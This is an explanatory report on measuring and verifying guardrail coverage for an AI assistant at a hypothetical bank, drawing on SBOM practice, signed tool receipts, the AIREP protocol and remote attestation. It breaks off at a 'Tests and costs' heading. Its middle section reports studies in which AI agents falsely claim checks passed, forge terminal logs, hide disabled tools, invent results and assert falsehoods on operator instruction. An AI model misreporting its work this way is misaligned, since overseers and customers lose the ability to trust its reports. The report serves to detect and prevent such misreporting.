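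What a guardrail checks also depends on how the operator connects it. If the operator applies the same AWS guardrail through a gateway called agentgateway, the gateway sends it tool results and ordinary messages by default, and the operator can add tool arguments. With Prisma AIRS, LiteLLM scans tool arguments but not tool descriptions, and it scans results from tools that use a common standard called MCP only if the operator sets up a separate mode. "We scan tool calls" could describe any of these arrangements, so a report should list the parts that the check covers.

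Microsoft Foundry's checks on tool calls and responses may not run for two reasons. First, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model underneath it. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks the user's input and the final output for violence but has no such control for tools, so Foundry doesn't scan the tool traffic for violence. Second, the tool has to support these checks. Microsoft lists eight supported tools, including Azure AI Search and Browser Automation. If an agent uses any other tool, the operator can configure the controls, but they have no effect on it.

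**Languages.** Microsoft trained and tested Azure's filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It states that the filters can work in many others but that quality may vary, and advises operators to run their own tests. If a customer writes to the bank in Polish, the filter will process the whole message, but the bank may not know how well the filter works in that language. Even a listed language can be too broad a label. "Chinese" arguably includes Cantonese, and in the forum post discussed earlier, a model mistook a Cantonese term for hand-clapping.

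Language coverage can also depend on the product tier an operator chooses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes a new "Standard" tier with broader language support, so two operators who both use Bedrock's content filters may get different protection in the same language.

Azure rates text as safe, low, medium or high for each type of harm, and the operator chooses the rating at which Azure blocks it. If the operator blocks only "high", text rated low or medium gets through. Microsoft's definition of medium self-harm content includes advice on how to perform self-harm. A reply containing such advice could therefore reach a customer even though the check finished, covered all of the text and rated it correctly.

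An operator could choose this setting by mistake, because Microsoft's overview of Foundry guardrails labels "High" as "Most restrictive" while describing it as flagging only the most severe content. Microsoft's older page on content filtering correctly describes blocking low, medium and high as the strictest configuration. An operator who trusted the "Most restrictive" label would pick the weakest setting short of turning the filter off.

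The coverage figure counts only the characters read, so the record needs separate fields for language and threshold. For the bank's self-harm check, an entry might be "4,000 of 4,000 characters, English, blocks medium and above".

### Coverage by risk, request and session

The bank's five required checks had different jobs on the same request, so each needs its own figure:

| Check | What it should have read | What it read and returned a finding on | Coverage |
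|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | The 4,000-character reply | All of it | 100% |
| Self-harm | The 4,000-character reply | All of it | 100% |
| Personal data | The reply and the 6,000-character PDF | The reply | 40% |
| Prompt attack | The customer's question | All of it | 100% |
| Grounding | The 4,000-character reply | Nothing | 0% |

The average of the five checks is 68 per cent, which matches none of them and would hide the complete failure of grounding. A customer worried about leaked personal details needs to know the 40 per cent figure.

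Now suppose the customer asks four more questions in the same session. Each gets another 4,000-character reply with no attachment, and the personal-data check reads all four. There are several ways to calculate its coverage for the session:

| Method | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 20,000 of 26,000 | 77% |
| Average of the five requests | (40 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 100) ÷ 5 | 88% |
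| Requests read in full | 4 of 5 | 80% |

All three are much higher than the 40 per cent for the first request, although nobody has checked the PDF since. Over a month of mostly short questions without attachments, the figure might approach 100 per cent even if the bank checked no PDFs. To make this gap visible, the bank could report coverage for attachments separately, or list the requests that fell below 100 per cent.

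Session coverage can also be much higher than coverage of individual requests without anything being wrong. Suppose a customer sends ten messages of 500 characters each. The application resends the earlier messages with each request, but the filter reads only the newest one. On the tenth request, the model receives 5,000 characters of the customer's text and the filter reads 500, or 10 per cent. Over the session, the filter has read all 5,000. The low figure is alarming only if an earlier check failed or somebody altered the resent history.

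### Reading everything and still missing the harm

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) advertises that guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images. Taken at face value, that means at least 12 of every 100 harmful items get past a guardrail that has checked them in full, and "up to" suggests some operators will do worse. To know how much harmful content gets through, an operator needs an error rate as well as a coverage figure.

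A check can also cover the whole output and miss a problem it wasn't designed to detect. In the "Hey Jude" stream, Azure correctly rated nearly 1,000 characters of lyrics "safe" in four categories. Only the check for protected material could detect the problem. If the operator hadn't switched that check on, the record would have shown high coverage and no findings.

Sometimes harm appears only when several pieces of text are read together. Suppose the bank's assistant reveals a 12-digit account number over three replies, four digits at a time. A filter that checks each reply separately may find only short, harmless numbers. Measured by characters, it has covered the whole session, even though it never checked the three replies together. To catch this leak, the bank would have to run the check on the whole conversation, and it should then measure coverage by the number of conversations checked.

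## Listing the checks that should run, and lessons from software bills of materials

The bank can see the gaps in its coverage table only because it has a list of five required checks. If someone deleted grounding from that list, the row showing 0 per cent would disappear and the average would rise from 68 to 85 per cent, without making the assistant any safer. A check that nobody called may leave no trace in a log, so readers can notice it is missing only by comparing the log with a list of what should have run.

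A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a software product. Work on SBOMs has dealt with how an author should mark gaps in a list and how far a reader can trust a list that looks complete. Both questions also matter for safety checks.

### What an SBOM contains

Most software includes code that its maker didn't write. When a researcher finds a security flaw in a widely used component, a company with good software bills of materials (SBOMs) can search them to find which of its products contain it. Without SBOMs, it may have to inspect the products one by one.

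The US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) sets out seven fields. Four identify a component by its supplier, name, version and any other unique identifiers, and a fifth shows which component includes which. The other two record who made the SBOM and when. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of an SBOM for deepface, a face-recognition library. One entry lists the component facenet-pytorch, its version (2.5.3) and its licence.

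Developers usually make an SBOM by running a generator, which typically reads two files in the source code. The manifest names the components that the developers chose. The lockfile gives the exact version of every component, including those that the chosen components need. A generator can also record components while the program is being built, or analyse the finished program. These methods can give different results, because the build may use a slightly different version of a component from the one the source code suggests. The US Department of Commerce therefore advises people who request an SBOM to get one made during the build.

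### Marking what the author doesn't know

Suppose an SBOM lists an image library with no components beneath it. Either the library has no components of its own, or the SBOM's author doesn't know what they are. Under the 2021 rule on "known unknowns", the author must make clear which is true. By default, readers should assume that a component's list of direct dependencies is incomplete unless the author states otherwise.

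The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since revised this guidance. *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025) was a draft for public comment. CISA said its new fields included the component's licence, its hash (a digital fingerprint of the file), the name of the tool that generated the SBOM, and whether it did so before, during or after the build.

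CISA published the final text, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), with 17 partner organisations in July 2026. It replaced the 2021 version but keeps those fields. The rule on unknowns now covers every required field, and SBOM authors should state whether they don't know a piece of information or are withholding it. An SBOM should also now list all components at every level, whereas the 2021 minimum was the top level.

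The 2026 text drops the 2021 default, which was to assume that a list is incomplete. If a component isn't in the SBOM, the reader should now be able to conclude that a new flaw in that component doesn't affect them. This makes a complete SBOM more useful, but it also makes an omission more dangerous, because the reader will wrongly conclude that they're unaffected. For safety checks, the 2021 default seems wiser, because an operator that hasn't said its list is complete probably hasn't verified that it is.

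CycloneDX, one of the two most widely used SBOM formats, lets authors make that statement in a form that software can read. A section called "compositions" attaches a value to all or part of the list:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `complete` | The author knows of nothing missing |
| `incomplete` | The author knows that something is missing |
| `unknown` | The author can't tell whether anything is missing |
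| `not_specified` | The author makes no statement either way |

Narrower versions of `incomplete` cover cases such as a list that includes only other companies' components. An author can also assign different values to different parts of one list. The bank, for example, could use `complete` for the list of checks it has configured and `unknown` for the list of filters built into its provider's model.

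A separate document, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), covers known flaws. A product can contain a flawed component without being at risk, perhaps because it never runs the faulty code. In a VEX document, the supplier gives the product one of four statuses for each flaw: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". The last is especially useful for honest reporting because, without it, a supplier would have to guess or stay silent until its engineers finished looking.

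The US Department of Commerce recommends keeping this information outside the SBOM and linking the two. An SBOM describes software at one moment, but researchers may discover a flaw in that software years later. The bank has a similar reason to keep its list of required checks separate from the results, which change with every request.

### Lists in the right format that are still wrong

SBOMs will soon be compulsory for many products. As Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require them from December 2027. They tested three popular generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on 2,050 projects written in JavaScript and 1,276 written in Rust, another programming language. For each project they made a fresh lockfile and measured how many of its components each generator reported:

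| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |

Much of the gap in JavaScript comes from a disagreement about what belongs on the list. Syft and Trivy are meant to leave out development dependencies, which programmers use to build and test software but which aren't part of the finished product. In one project, Syft reported all 2,249 components in the finished product and none of the 4,930 development dependencies. Its coverage was 100 per cent if only the finished product counts, and 31 per cent if development dependencies count too. Both figures are defensible, since customers mainly care about what is in the product but attackers have also targeted development tools.

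The bigger problem is that a reader may not know which kinds of components a generator counts. Syft included development dependencies in some other JavaScript projects because it handles lockfile formats differently. Prado and colleagues recommend that SBOMs label each component's role so that readers can filter the list themselves.

Some of the other gaps are harder to defend. Trivy sometimes left out a development tool but kept one of that tool's components, which then appeared to be part of the product. The version of cdxgen in the study silently skipped any lockfile in a folder named "examples". When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs without an error or a warning. A reader who followed the 2026 guidance could conclude from an empty SBOM that no newly discovered flaw affects the product.

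Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM generators on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python. All six filled in every mandatory field in the SBOM formats, but pairs of generators agreed on an average of only 8 to 13 per cent of packages, depending on the language. The researchers call the perfect scores on mandatory fields an "illusion of completeness" because those fields describe the SBOM document itself, such as its format and version, and not the software.

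The 8 to 13 per cent figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because the researchers divided the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list. If one generator lists 10 packages and another lists the same 10 plus 90 more, their agreement is 10 per cent, even though they don't contradict each other. Some pairs also agreed much more than average, with Syft and cdxgen agreeing on 64 per cent of packages in Java projects. Still, a company that receives a single SBOM can't easily tell whether it has the list of 10 or the list of 100.

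Generators also differ on details. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compares tools from GitHub and Microsoft. For projects written in the Go language, the tools' lists matched on 76.8 per cent of components, but on only 32.6 per cent when the version had to match too. The version matters because a flaw often affects only some versions of a component. Updating a generator can also change its list. When Wang and colleagues repeated their tests a year later, the lists from a generator's old and new versions matched on only about half of the packages, on average.

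These studies suggest that CISA is too optimistic when it says SBOM data has improved enough since 2021 that recipients can expect it to be accurate. The studies tested popular open-source projects, and results might differ for commercial software, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be much better. A digital signature wouldn't fix the problem, because an author can sign a list that is wrong.

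The bank could make the same mistakes with a list of safety checks. It could fill in every field for four checks and forget the fifth, or count attachments in one product and ignore them in another.

### Bills of materials for AI

An ordinary SBOM for the bank's assistant would list the software libraries in the bank's own application. It might not include the model or the rented filters, which run on the provider's computers. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 extend bills of materials to AI. They mainly cover models and data, but some could also include safety checks.

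Guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) is probably the most authoritative, because the cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries published it jointly. It is voluntary and covers models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance, among other things. Its "Security controls" field describes a system's protections, such as input and output filters and controls against prompt injection (another name for a prompt attack). The bank could name its checks in this field.

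The G7 guidance has no separate fields for a filter's threshold, the content it must check or what happens when it fails, so an operator could write only "input/output filters". It also has no field for whether a filter ran on a particular request, which is reasonable in a document that describes a system's design. CISA adds no AI fields and refers readers to the G7 guidance.

Academic proposals vary in how they cover safeguards. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) includes a field called "Mitigations" for safeguards that prevent misuse. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds a field for runtime conditions, but its examples are technical settings such as batch size and processor type, not checks on the model's output. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a "Decision Bill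 of Materials" that records oversight mechanisms along with training data and algorithms.

An operator can therefore find a place to list its safety checks, but it will probably have to add the details that make the list useful for measuring coverage.

### An inventory for the bank

The bank's inventory could look like this, with invented versions and thresholds:

| Check | Version | Threshold | Must read | If it can't run | Unknown or withheld |
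|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 4.1 | Blocks medium and above | Every reply | Block the reply | Accuracy in Polish unknown |
| Self-harm | 4.1 | Blocks medium and above | Every reply | Block the reply | Accuracy in Polish unknown |
| Personal data | 2.0 | Blocks any match | Every reply and every attachment | Block the reply | Accuracy on scanned pages unknown |
| Prompt attack | Unknown | Withheld | Every customer question | Block the reply | Provider doesn't publish the version; bank withholds the threshold |
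| Grounding | 1.2 | Blocks scores below 0.7 | Every reply | Send the reply with a notice | None identified |

The last column follows the 2026 rule that separates "unknown" from "withheld". The bank doesn't know the version of its prompt-attack filter because the provider doesn't publish it. It knows the threshold but leaves it out of the public copy because an attacker could use it to write prompts that score just below it. An auditor could reasonably ask the bank for the threshold, but the bank couldn't supply the version.

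"None identified" means the bank looked for gaps in its knowledge of the grounding check and found none. If that cell were blank, a reader should assume that nobody had looked, as under the 2021 default.

### From the inventory to a single request

An SBOM describes a fixed release, so one list can serve everyone who installs it. The bank's required checks vary by request, so its inventory is a set of rules that the bank's software has to apply to each request to work out which entries the record should contain. A reply without attachments needs five entries. Each attachment adds one, because the personal-data check must read it, so a reply with three PDFs needs eight.

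For the question about mortgage fees, the inventory gives only the number of entries, six. The inventory would be the same if every filter had crashed, so an operator can't use it as evidence that any check ran.

Comparing the inventory with the record can also catch a problem that failing closed would miss. The bank's policy is to block a reply if the personal-data check can't run. But the bank's software never sent the PDF to the check, so there was no error to trigger the block. If the software listed the six required entries before sending the reply, it would find that one had no result, and it could hold the reply until somebody fixed the problem.

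The inventory also needs a version number and a date. CISA warns that online services change so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm the companies that produce the services and those that run them. The bank's rented filters could change just as often, and its own policies will also change. If each request's record includes the version number of the inventory that applied, someone who investigates a complaint a year later can use the right list.

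An outsider can sometimes find components missing from a software bill of materials by analysing the finished program, because they are in the product whether or not anyone lists them. But someone has to decide which checks to require, and no scan of the bank's assistant can find a check that the bank should have required but didn't. Finding that omission requires somebody to think about what could go wrong and compare that with the list.

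The bank's inventory, for example, requires the harmful-content check to read replies but not attachments, although abusive text in a PDF could upset a customer just as much. That check's coverage on the mortgage request was 100 per cent, but it would fall to 40 per cent, the same as for personal data, if the bank added attachments to the requirement.

The bank may have a good reason for leaving attachments out; perhaps its staff write every PDF that the assistant can send. But a reader can't tell from the inventory whether the bank chose to leave them out or forgot them. Software suppliers can avoid the same ambiguity about a flaw by publishing a VEX status of "not affected". The bank could similarly add a line to the inventory: "Attachments: not required for harmful content, because bank staff write and review them."

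## Who vouches for the report

The bank's inventory determines how many entries a request's record should have, but it doesn't ensure that they are true. If the personal-data row reads "Completed, nothing found", an auditor still needs to know who or what wrote that and what would have prevented a false entry.

Such a record commonly comes from one of four sources, which differ in how hard they are to falsify. In the hardest to falsify, an outside witness signs a fingerprint of the records so that the operator can't rewrite them later.

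| Source | What can go wrong through carelessness | What a dishonest party can do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model's own statement | The model claims a check that never ran | Instruct the model to claim that every check passed |
| The operator's unsigned log | The software logs a failed check as a pass | Edit, add or delete entries at any time |
| A signed record | The software signs a wrong entry | Sign a false entry, or delete a true one, if they hold the key |
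| A signed record with an independent witness | The software signs a wrong entry and the witness vouches for it | Sign a false entry before the witness sees it, or never record the event |

### The model's own statement

Asking an assistant is the easiest way to find out whether it checked something, but a language model can write "I scanned the attachment and found no personal data" whether or not a scan took place.

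Most of the evidence on how accurately AI systems report their own checks comes from coding agents, which run tests on their work and then report what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions with developers. In 162 of them (37 per cent), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the session's records supported.

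The researchers also classified 339 such claims from a separate set of cases, in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Only 21 misreported the outcome of a check. In one of these, the agent ran Biome, a tool that looks for errors and bad formatting in code, but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". Those lines showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", although the lines showed only that the check had completed, not that it had found nothing. A later run found a formatting error.

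In another 56 claims, agents treated a real edit or a narrow test as proof of something larger. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next try.

*AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. Records contradicted six of the coding agents' reports on what they had built. In four of the six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its finished program produced the required results in both development cases, but the finished file differed from every version it had run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent's admission that a check failed deserves more weight than its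 claim that one passed.

The closest parallel to a skipped safety check is a test in which researchers break a tool and see whether the model reports the problem. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models questions about a file after disabling the tools for reading it. The models' rates of failing to report the problem ranged from 27.5 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi-k2.

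Some newer models do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a test that gave models tasks that would normally need a web search when their search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention in its final message that the tool was unavailable 77.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 1.6 per cent. These figures are from an appendix OpenAI added later in September. The card's main text gives a gap of only about tenfold, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

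Newer models aren't always better, though. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported how its models responded when users asked them to run code or read files but gave them no tools to do so. Claude Mythos 5 invented a result for 13 per cent of the prompts, compared with 5 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

None of these rates applies directly to everyday use. Anthropic built its test from prompts that an older model had failed, and Guo and colleagues made the requested task impossible. Broader tests can give much lower rates. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports an average rate of covert actions across 24 test environments of 2.46 per cent for GPT-5 and 5.12 per cent for the older o3. The 37 per cent from Yang and colleagues is the most realistic figure, because they sampled ordinary sessions, but it covers every kind of claim about coding work.

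Asking the model for proof doesn't help much, because a log in its reply is still only the model's own statement. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 86 incidents in which a coding agent claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something, and 53 in which it forged the evidence, for instance by writing a fake terminal log.

The operator can also decide what the model says. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow an operator's instructions to assert things it knows are false. A dishonest bank could try adding "Tell customers that all five checks passed" to its assistant's instructions.

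### The operator's log

An ordinary program usually writes the operator's log, so the model can't invent entries unless it has permission to edit the file. Even an unsigned log is therefore useful for catching the model's false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each coding report along with the record of the session. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent of those the researchers had identified. When they built a detector around the same model and told it what kinds of discrepancy to look for, it caught 87 per cent, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct.

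The log can be wrong, as in the earlier example of Fiddler, whose default setting returns a normal verdict when a scan fails. It also doesn't protect outsiders from the operator. If a customer complains that the assistant disclosed an account number, a bank employee could change "failed" to "completed" in the log without leaving a trace, so even an honest bank couldn't prove that its log was unaltered.

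### Receipts that the model can't forge

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, presents a system called NabaOS, which signs a record of every tool call. The agent's runtime, not the model, carries out those calls, so it can record them without relying on the model. The process has four steps:

1. The runtime writes a receipt containing the tool's name, hashes of the input and the output, the number of results, some key facts (such as an email's sender), the time and the duration.
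2. The runtime signs the receipt using HMAC, a method that combines data with a secret key to produce a short code. The model sees the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key.
3. The model writes its answer and labels the source of each claim, for example "direct tool output", "inference" or "nothing found". Basu takes the categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy concerned with how people come to know things.
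4. A separate program looks up each receipt and compares it with the claim.

If the bank's assistant claimed to have scanned the PDF, the program would find no receipt for that scan and would flag the claim. All this adds less than 15 milliseconds to a reply.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated replies in four languages. Two-thirds contained a planted error, divided equally among six types:

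| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact from the tool | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system also raised false alarms on 4 per cent of the correct replies. A common alternative, asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers, caught 45 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the correct replies.

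These results are promising, but the numbers are not entirely consistent. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91 per cent, yet the rates for the six equal-sized groups average 87 per cent. Basu also calls the detection of invented tool calls deterministic, so it is odd that the system missed nearly 6 per cent of them.

False alarms would matter more in practice than in the test, because most real replies are presumably correct. If one in 20 of the bank's replies misstated a tool's result, 1,000 replies would produce about 45 correct alarms and 38 false ones.

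Basu lists several limits. The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The labels depend on the model's cooperation, and models supplied them only 85 to 92 per cent of the time. A dishonest model could label every inference as direct tool output, although the system would still catch invented calls and wrong counts. If a tool returns bad data, the receipt will record it as returned.

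The receipt also has no field for execution status. If the personal-data filter timed out and the runtime recorded zero results, the claim "no personal data found" would match the receipt. The signature seems to cover less than Basu intends. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula leaves out both that number and the key facts. A program could catch the change by comparing the receipt with the tool's original output, whose hash is in the formula, but only if the runtime had kept that output.

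A genuine receipt can also mislead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a coding session in which a replaced configuration file allowed tests to run on substitute code. The tests could pass even if no one had repaired the original code, and a receipt would correctly record that they had passed.

For a customer or regulator, the biggest problem is probably that HMAC uses the same secret key to sign a record and to verify it, so anyone who can check the bank's receipts can also forge them. The bank therefore can't safely share the key with outsiders, who can't verify the receipts without it. Tool receipts protect an operator from its own model, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

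### AIREP: signed records with a witness

Public-key signatures solve the problem of the shared key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone verify a signature but not create one. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a protocol that uses these signatures to record what happens when a safety check or policy makes a decision. Abak, an independent researcher, published it in August 2026 and revised it in September. The protocol is still experimental.

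AIREP has four types of record. Suppose the bank's personal-data check finds an account number in a reply, and the checking service tells the web server to mask it:

| Record type | What it reports | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the check or policy decided | Mask the number |
| Control | Whether an instruction was sent, received or failed to arrive | The checking service sent the instruction, and the web server received it |
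| Execution | Whether the action was executed, failed or suppressed | The web server masked the number |
| Effect | What an observer saw afterwards | A monitoring program saw the masked number on the customer's page |

An ordinary log might record all of this in one line, "account number masked", which the checking service could have written before the web server did anything. In AIREP, a record of one stage doesn't count as evidence that the next stage happened. For example, the checking service's record that it sent the instruction doesn't establish that the web server received it. An Effect record must also state whether the observer was independent of the program that acted.

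The Control and Execution records contain hashes of the authorised action and the executed action. If a supervisor approves a £50 refund and the system pays £500, the hashes won't match.

Every record also has two scope fields, `covers` and `does_not_cover`. For the mortgage request, the bank could list the reply under `covers` and the PDF under `does_not_cover`. Once the bank has signed the record, nobody else can delete the mention of the PDF without invalidating the signature. But the bank writes both fields itself, so it could have left the PDF out from the start.

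AIREP grades the evidence for each record in three assurance classes. AIREP-Core means the record has the right format and consistent hashes. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old record breaks the chain. The chain is weak protection against the operator, who can write a whole new one with matching hashes.

**AIREP-Authenticated** means the record also carries a valid signature from a key the reader has accepted. A key merely listed in the record doesn't count, since a forger could list one too. If the reader learns that the owner has revoked the key, perhaps because somebody stole it, the record drops back to Core.

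**AIREP-Witnessed** adds an independent witness, who signs the hash of the newest record, the length of the chain and the time. Because each hash depends on the previous record, the signature covers every earlier record too. If the bank later deletes the last ten entries or rewrites an old one, the chain will no longer match what the witness signed. The witness needs a different key from the bank's, but one company can own two keys, so the reader also has to accept that the witness is independent. Even then, a corrupt witness could sign two versions of the chain and show them to different people, who would discover this only by comparing what they were shown.

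A reader who has several records can check whether they agree with each other. AIREP calls this reconciliation, and each comparison has one of five results:

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `SATISFIED` | The condition holds in the records supplied | The authorised and executed actions match |
| `FAILURE` | The condition doesn't hold, or a record reports a failure | The web server reports that masking failed |
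| `MISSING` | A necessary record is absent | There is no Execution record |
| `NOT_EVALUATED` | An earlier problem prevents the comparison | A record refers to another in a way that doesn't resolve |
| `INDETERMINATE` | The records don't settle the question | One record reports success, another reports failure, and their order is unclear |

The classes and the states both follow Abak's rule that "an unevaluated prerequisite is never a pass." If a reader can't check the signature because nobody has supplied a trusted key, the record stays at Core and the result names the missing step. Similarly, if the bank has ten web servers and doesn't list them, complete records from three can't establish that all ten masked the number, so that question stays `NOT_EVALUATED`.

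The rule is easy to break by accident. Joel Hillier, an outside developer, wrote his own program to verify AIREP records and ran it on Abak's test cases. Its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. In the other case, the key had been revoked, so Hillier's program never tested the signature and reported `NOT_EVALUATED`, but Abak's test package listed `PASS` as the expected result. According to the project's own records, the error was in the package.

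AIREP needs more testing before anyone relies on it. No outsider has yet produced records in the current version for another outsider to verify, and Abak hasn't measured how well the system would handle heavy traffic. No independent party has done a comprehensive security audit.

The first limit Abak lists is that "a valid signature does not make a producer honest," and better engineering won't remove it. The bank can sign a record of a scan that never happened. The witness will vouch for that record too, because it receives only a hash, which doesn't show whether the scan took place. The bank can also leave an embarrassing event out of the chain.

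If a gateway signs the normal verdict that Fiddler returns after a failed scan, the record could reach AIREP's highest class and still be wrong, even though nobody lied. Special hardware can partly address this problem by signing a statement of which code was running, but it can't make that code's results correct.

### A high rating for a narrow target

Security engineers have long known that buyers can misread a high assurance rating. Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, has Evaluation Assurance Levels from EAL1, for basic functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. Before an evaluation starts, a document called the security target sets out which parts of the product the evaluators will examine, in what configuration, and which threats the product should resist. The level reflects only how rigorously they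 examined that target, so a product can have a high rating even if the target left out much of the product or assumed weak attackers.

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had earned EAL4, a fairly high level for a commercial operating system. The evaluation used a set of US government requirements called the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and aimed to protect against accidental or casual attempts to break in.

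Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the rating was therefore close to meaningless for most customers, whose computers were exposed to hostile strangers on the internet. Microsoft emphasised that the evaluation also covered features outside the profile, such as file encryption and Active Directory, which manages accounts across a company's network.

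Both sides had a point. The evaluators had examined a complicated product carefully, and Microsoft had included more in the target than required. But the extra features didn't change the assumption about attackers. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. A customer who had read "EAL4" as "safe to put on the internet" would have been badly misled, even though the certificate was genuine.

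The bank could mislead customers in the same way by advertising its safety records as "AIREP-Witnessed". That label could be accurate for the mortgage request even if the record covered the reply but omitted the PDF. To avoid this, the bank should publish the assurance class next to the coverage figure and list the kinds of harm the check looks for.

### What SLSA and in-toto add

Software developers have a more recent system of levels, called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its build levels concern the record of how a piece of software was made:

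- **Level 1:** the maker supplies a record of the build, which may be unsigned.
- **Level 2:** a hosted build service creates the record and signs it.
- **Level 3:** the service also keeps the signing key away from the steps of the build itself, so a malicious step can't forge the record.

Level 3, like Basu's receipts, keeps the key away from whatever the record describes. Operators can ask of any signed safety record whether the model, or a tool it controls, could have reached the key. Like an EAL, a SLSA level has a narrow subject, so a program full of security flaws can reach Level 3 if the build service recorded its build properly.

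A related project, in-toto, provides a standard format for signed statements about software. One kind of statement reports test results. It identifies the tested file by its hash, describes the test configuration, and gives an overall result of passed, warned or failed. It can also list the individual tests under each result.

The hash helps catch a kind of error that a signature alone would miss. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, separates numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers that the agent reported for the wrong experiment. Coding agents also make the second mistake. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version. If the bank's record included a hash of the exact text each check read, nobody could present a clean result for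 an early draft as the result for the reply the customer saw.

The in-toto format has lists for tests that passed, warned and failed, but not for tests that were skipped or never finished. The bank would struggle to record its grounding check, which timed out. If the bank listed it under "failed", readers would probably think the check had found an unsupported statement. If the bank left it off all three lists, the statement could still be correctly signed and give the overall result as "passed", based on the other four checks.

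## Cryptographic proof that a check ran

The bank's own software writes the record, so the bank can sign a record of a scan that never happened. Remote attestation makes that lie much harder to tell. The bank publishes the program that runs the checks, and a part of the computer that the bank doesn't control signs a statement of which program the computer loaded.

That part is a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer isolated from the rest of the machine by the hardware or by the software that manages virtual machines. The operator can start a program inside it but can't alter the running program or read its memory. Phones use these environments for fingerprint and face recognition, and AWS rents them out as Nitro Enclaves.

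### How remote attestation works

Proof-of-Guardrail, the system that Jin and colleagues built, relies on this technique. If the bank used it, a proof for one reply would involve these steps:

1. The bank publishes a wrapper program, which contains the safety check and passes every message between the customer and the assistant.
2. The bank loads the wrapper into the trusted execution environment, which computes a hash of the program, called the measurement. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement.
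3. The bank adds its private assistant, including any secret instructions. The measurement doesn't cover these, so the bank never has to reveal them.
4. A customer asks a question. The wrapper runs the assistant, applies the check and produces a reply.
5. The wrapper computes a hash of the question and the reply.
6. The environment signs a document containing the measurement and the hash, using a key that the bank can't reach.
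7. The customer verifies the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the published code, and hashes the question and reply to see whether they match the document.

The signed document contains no entry for a safety check, so the customer has to infer that the check ran. The measurement identifies the program, but someone has to read that program's code to see whether it ever releases a reply without running the check first.

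This process has three roles. The attester is the environment that produces the signed document, the verifier decides whether the document is valid, and the relying party acts on the result, for example by taking out a mortgage. In Jin and colleagues' design, the user is both verifier and relying party. Few bank customers will rebuild a program from its source code, so a regulator or consumer group might act as verifier instead, and customers would have to trust that verifier.

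The verifier also needs to know which measurement to expect. According to Jin and colleagues, the verifier can rebuild the program from source or compute the measurement from a finished copy that the developer releases. The second method is easier, but it doesn't show that the finished copy matches the published source. Each update to the wrapper produces a new measurement, so the verifier has to repeat this work each time.

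### Tests and costs

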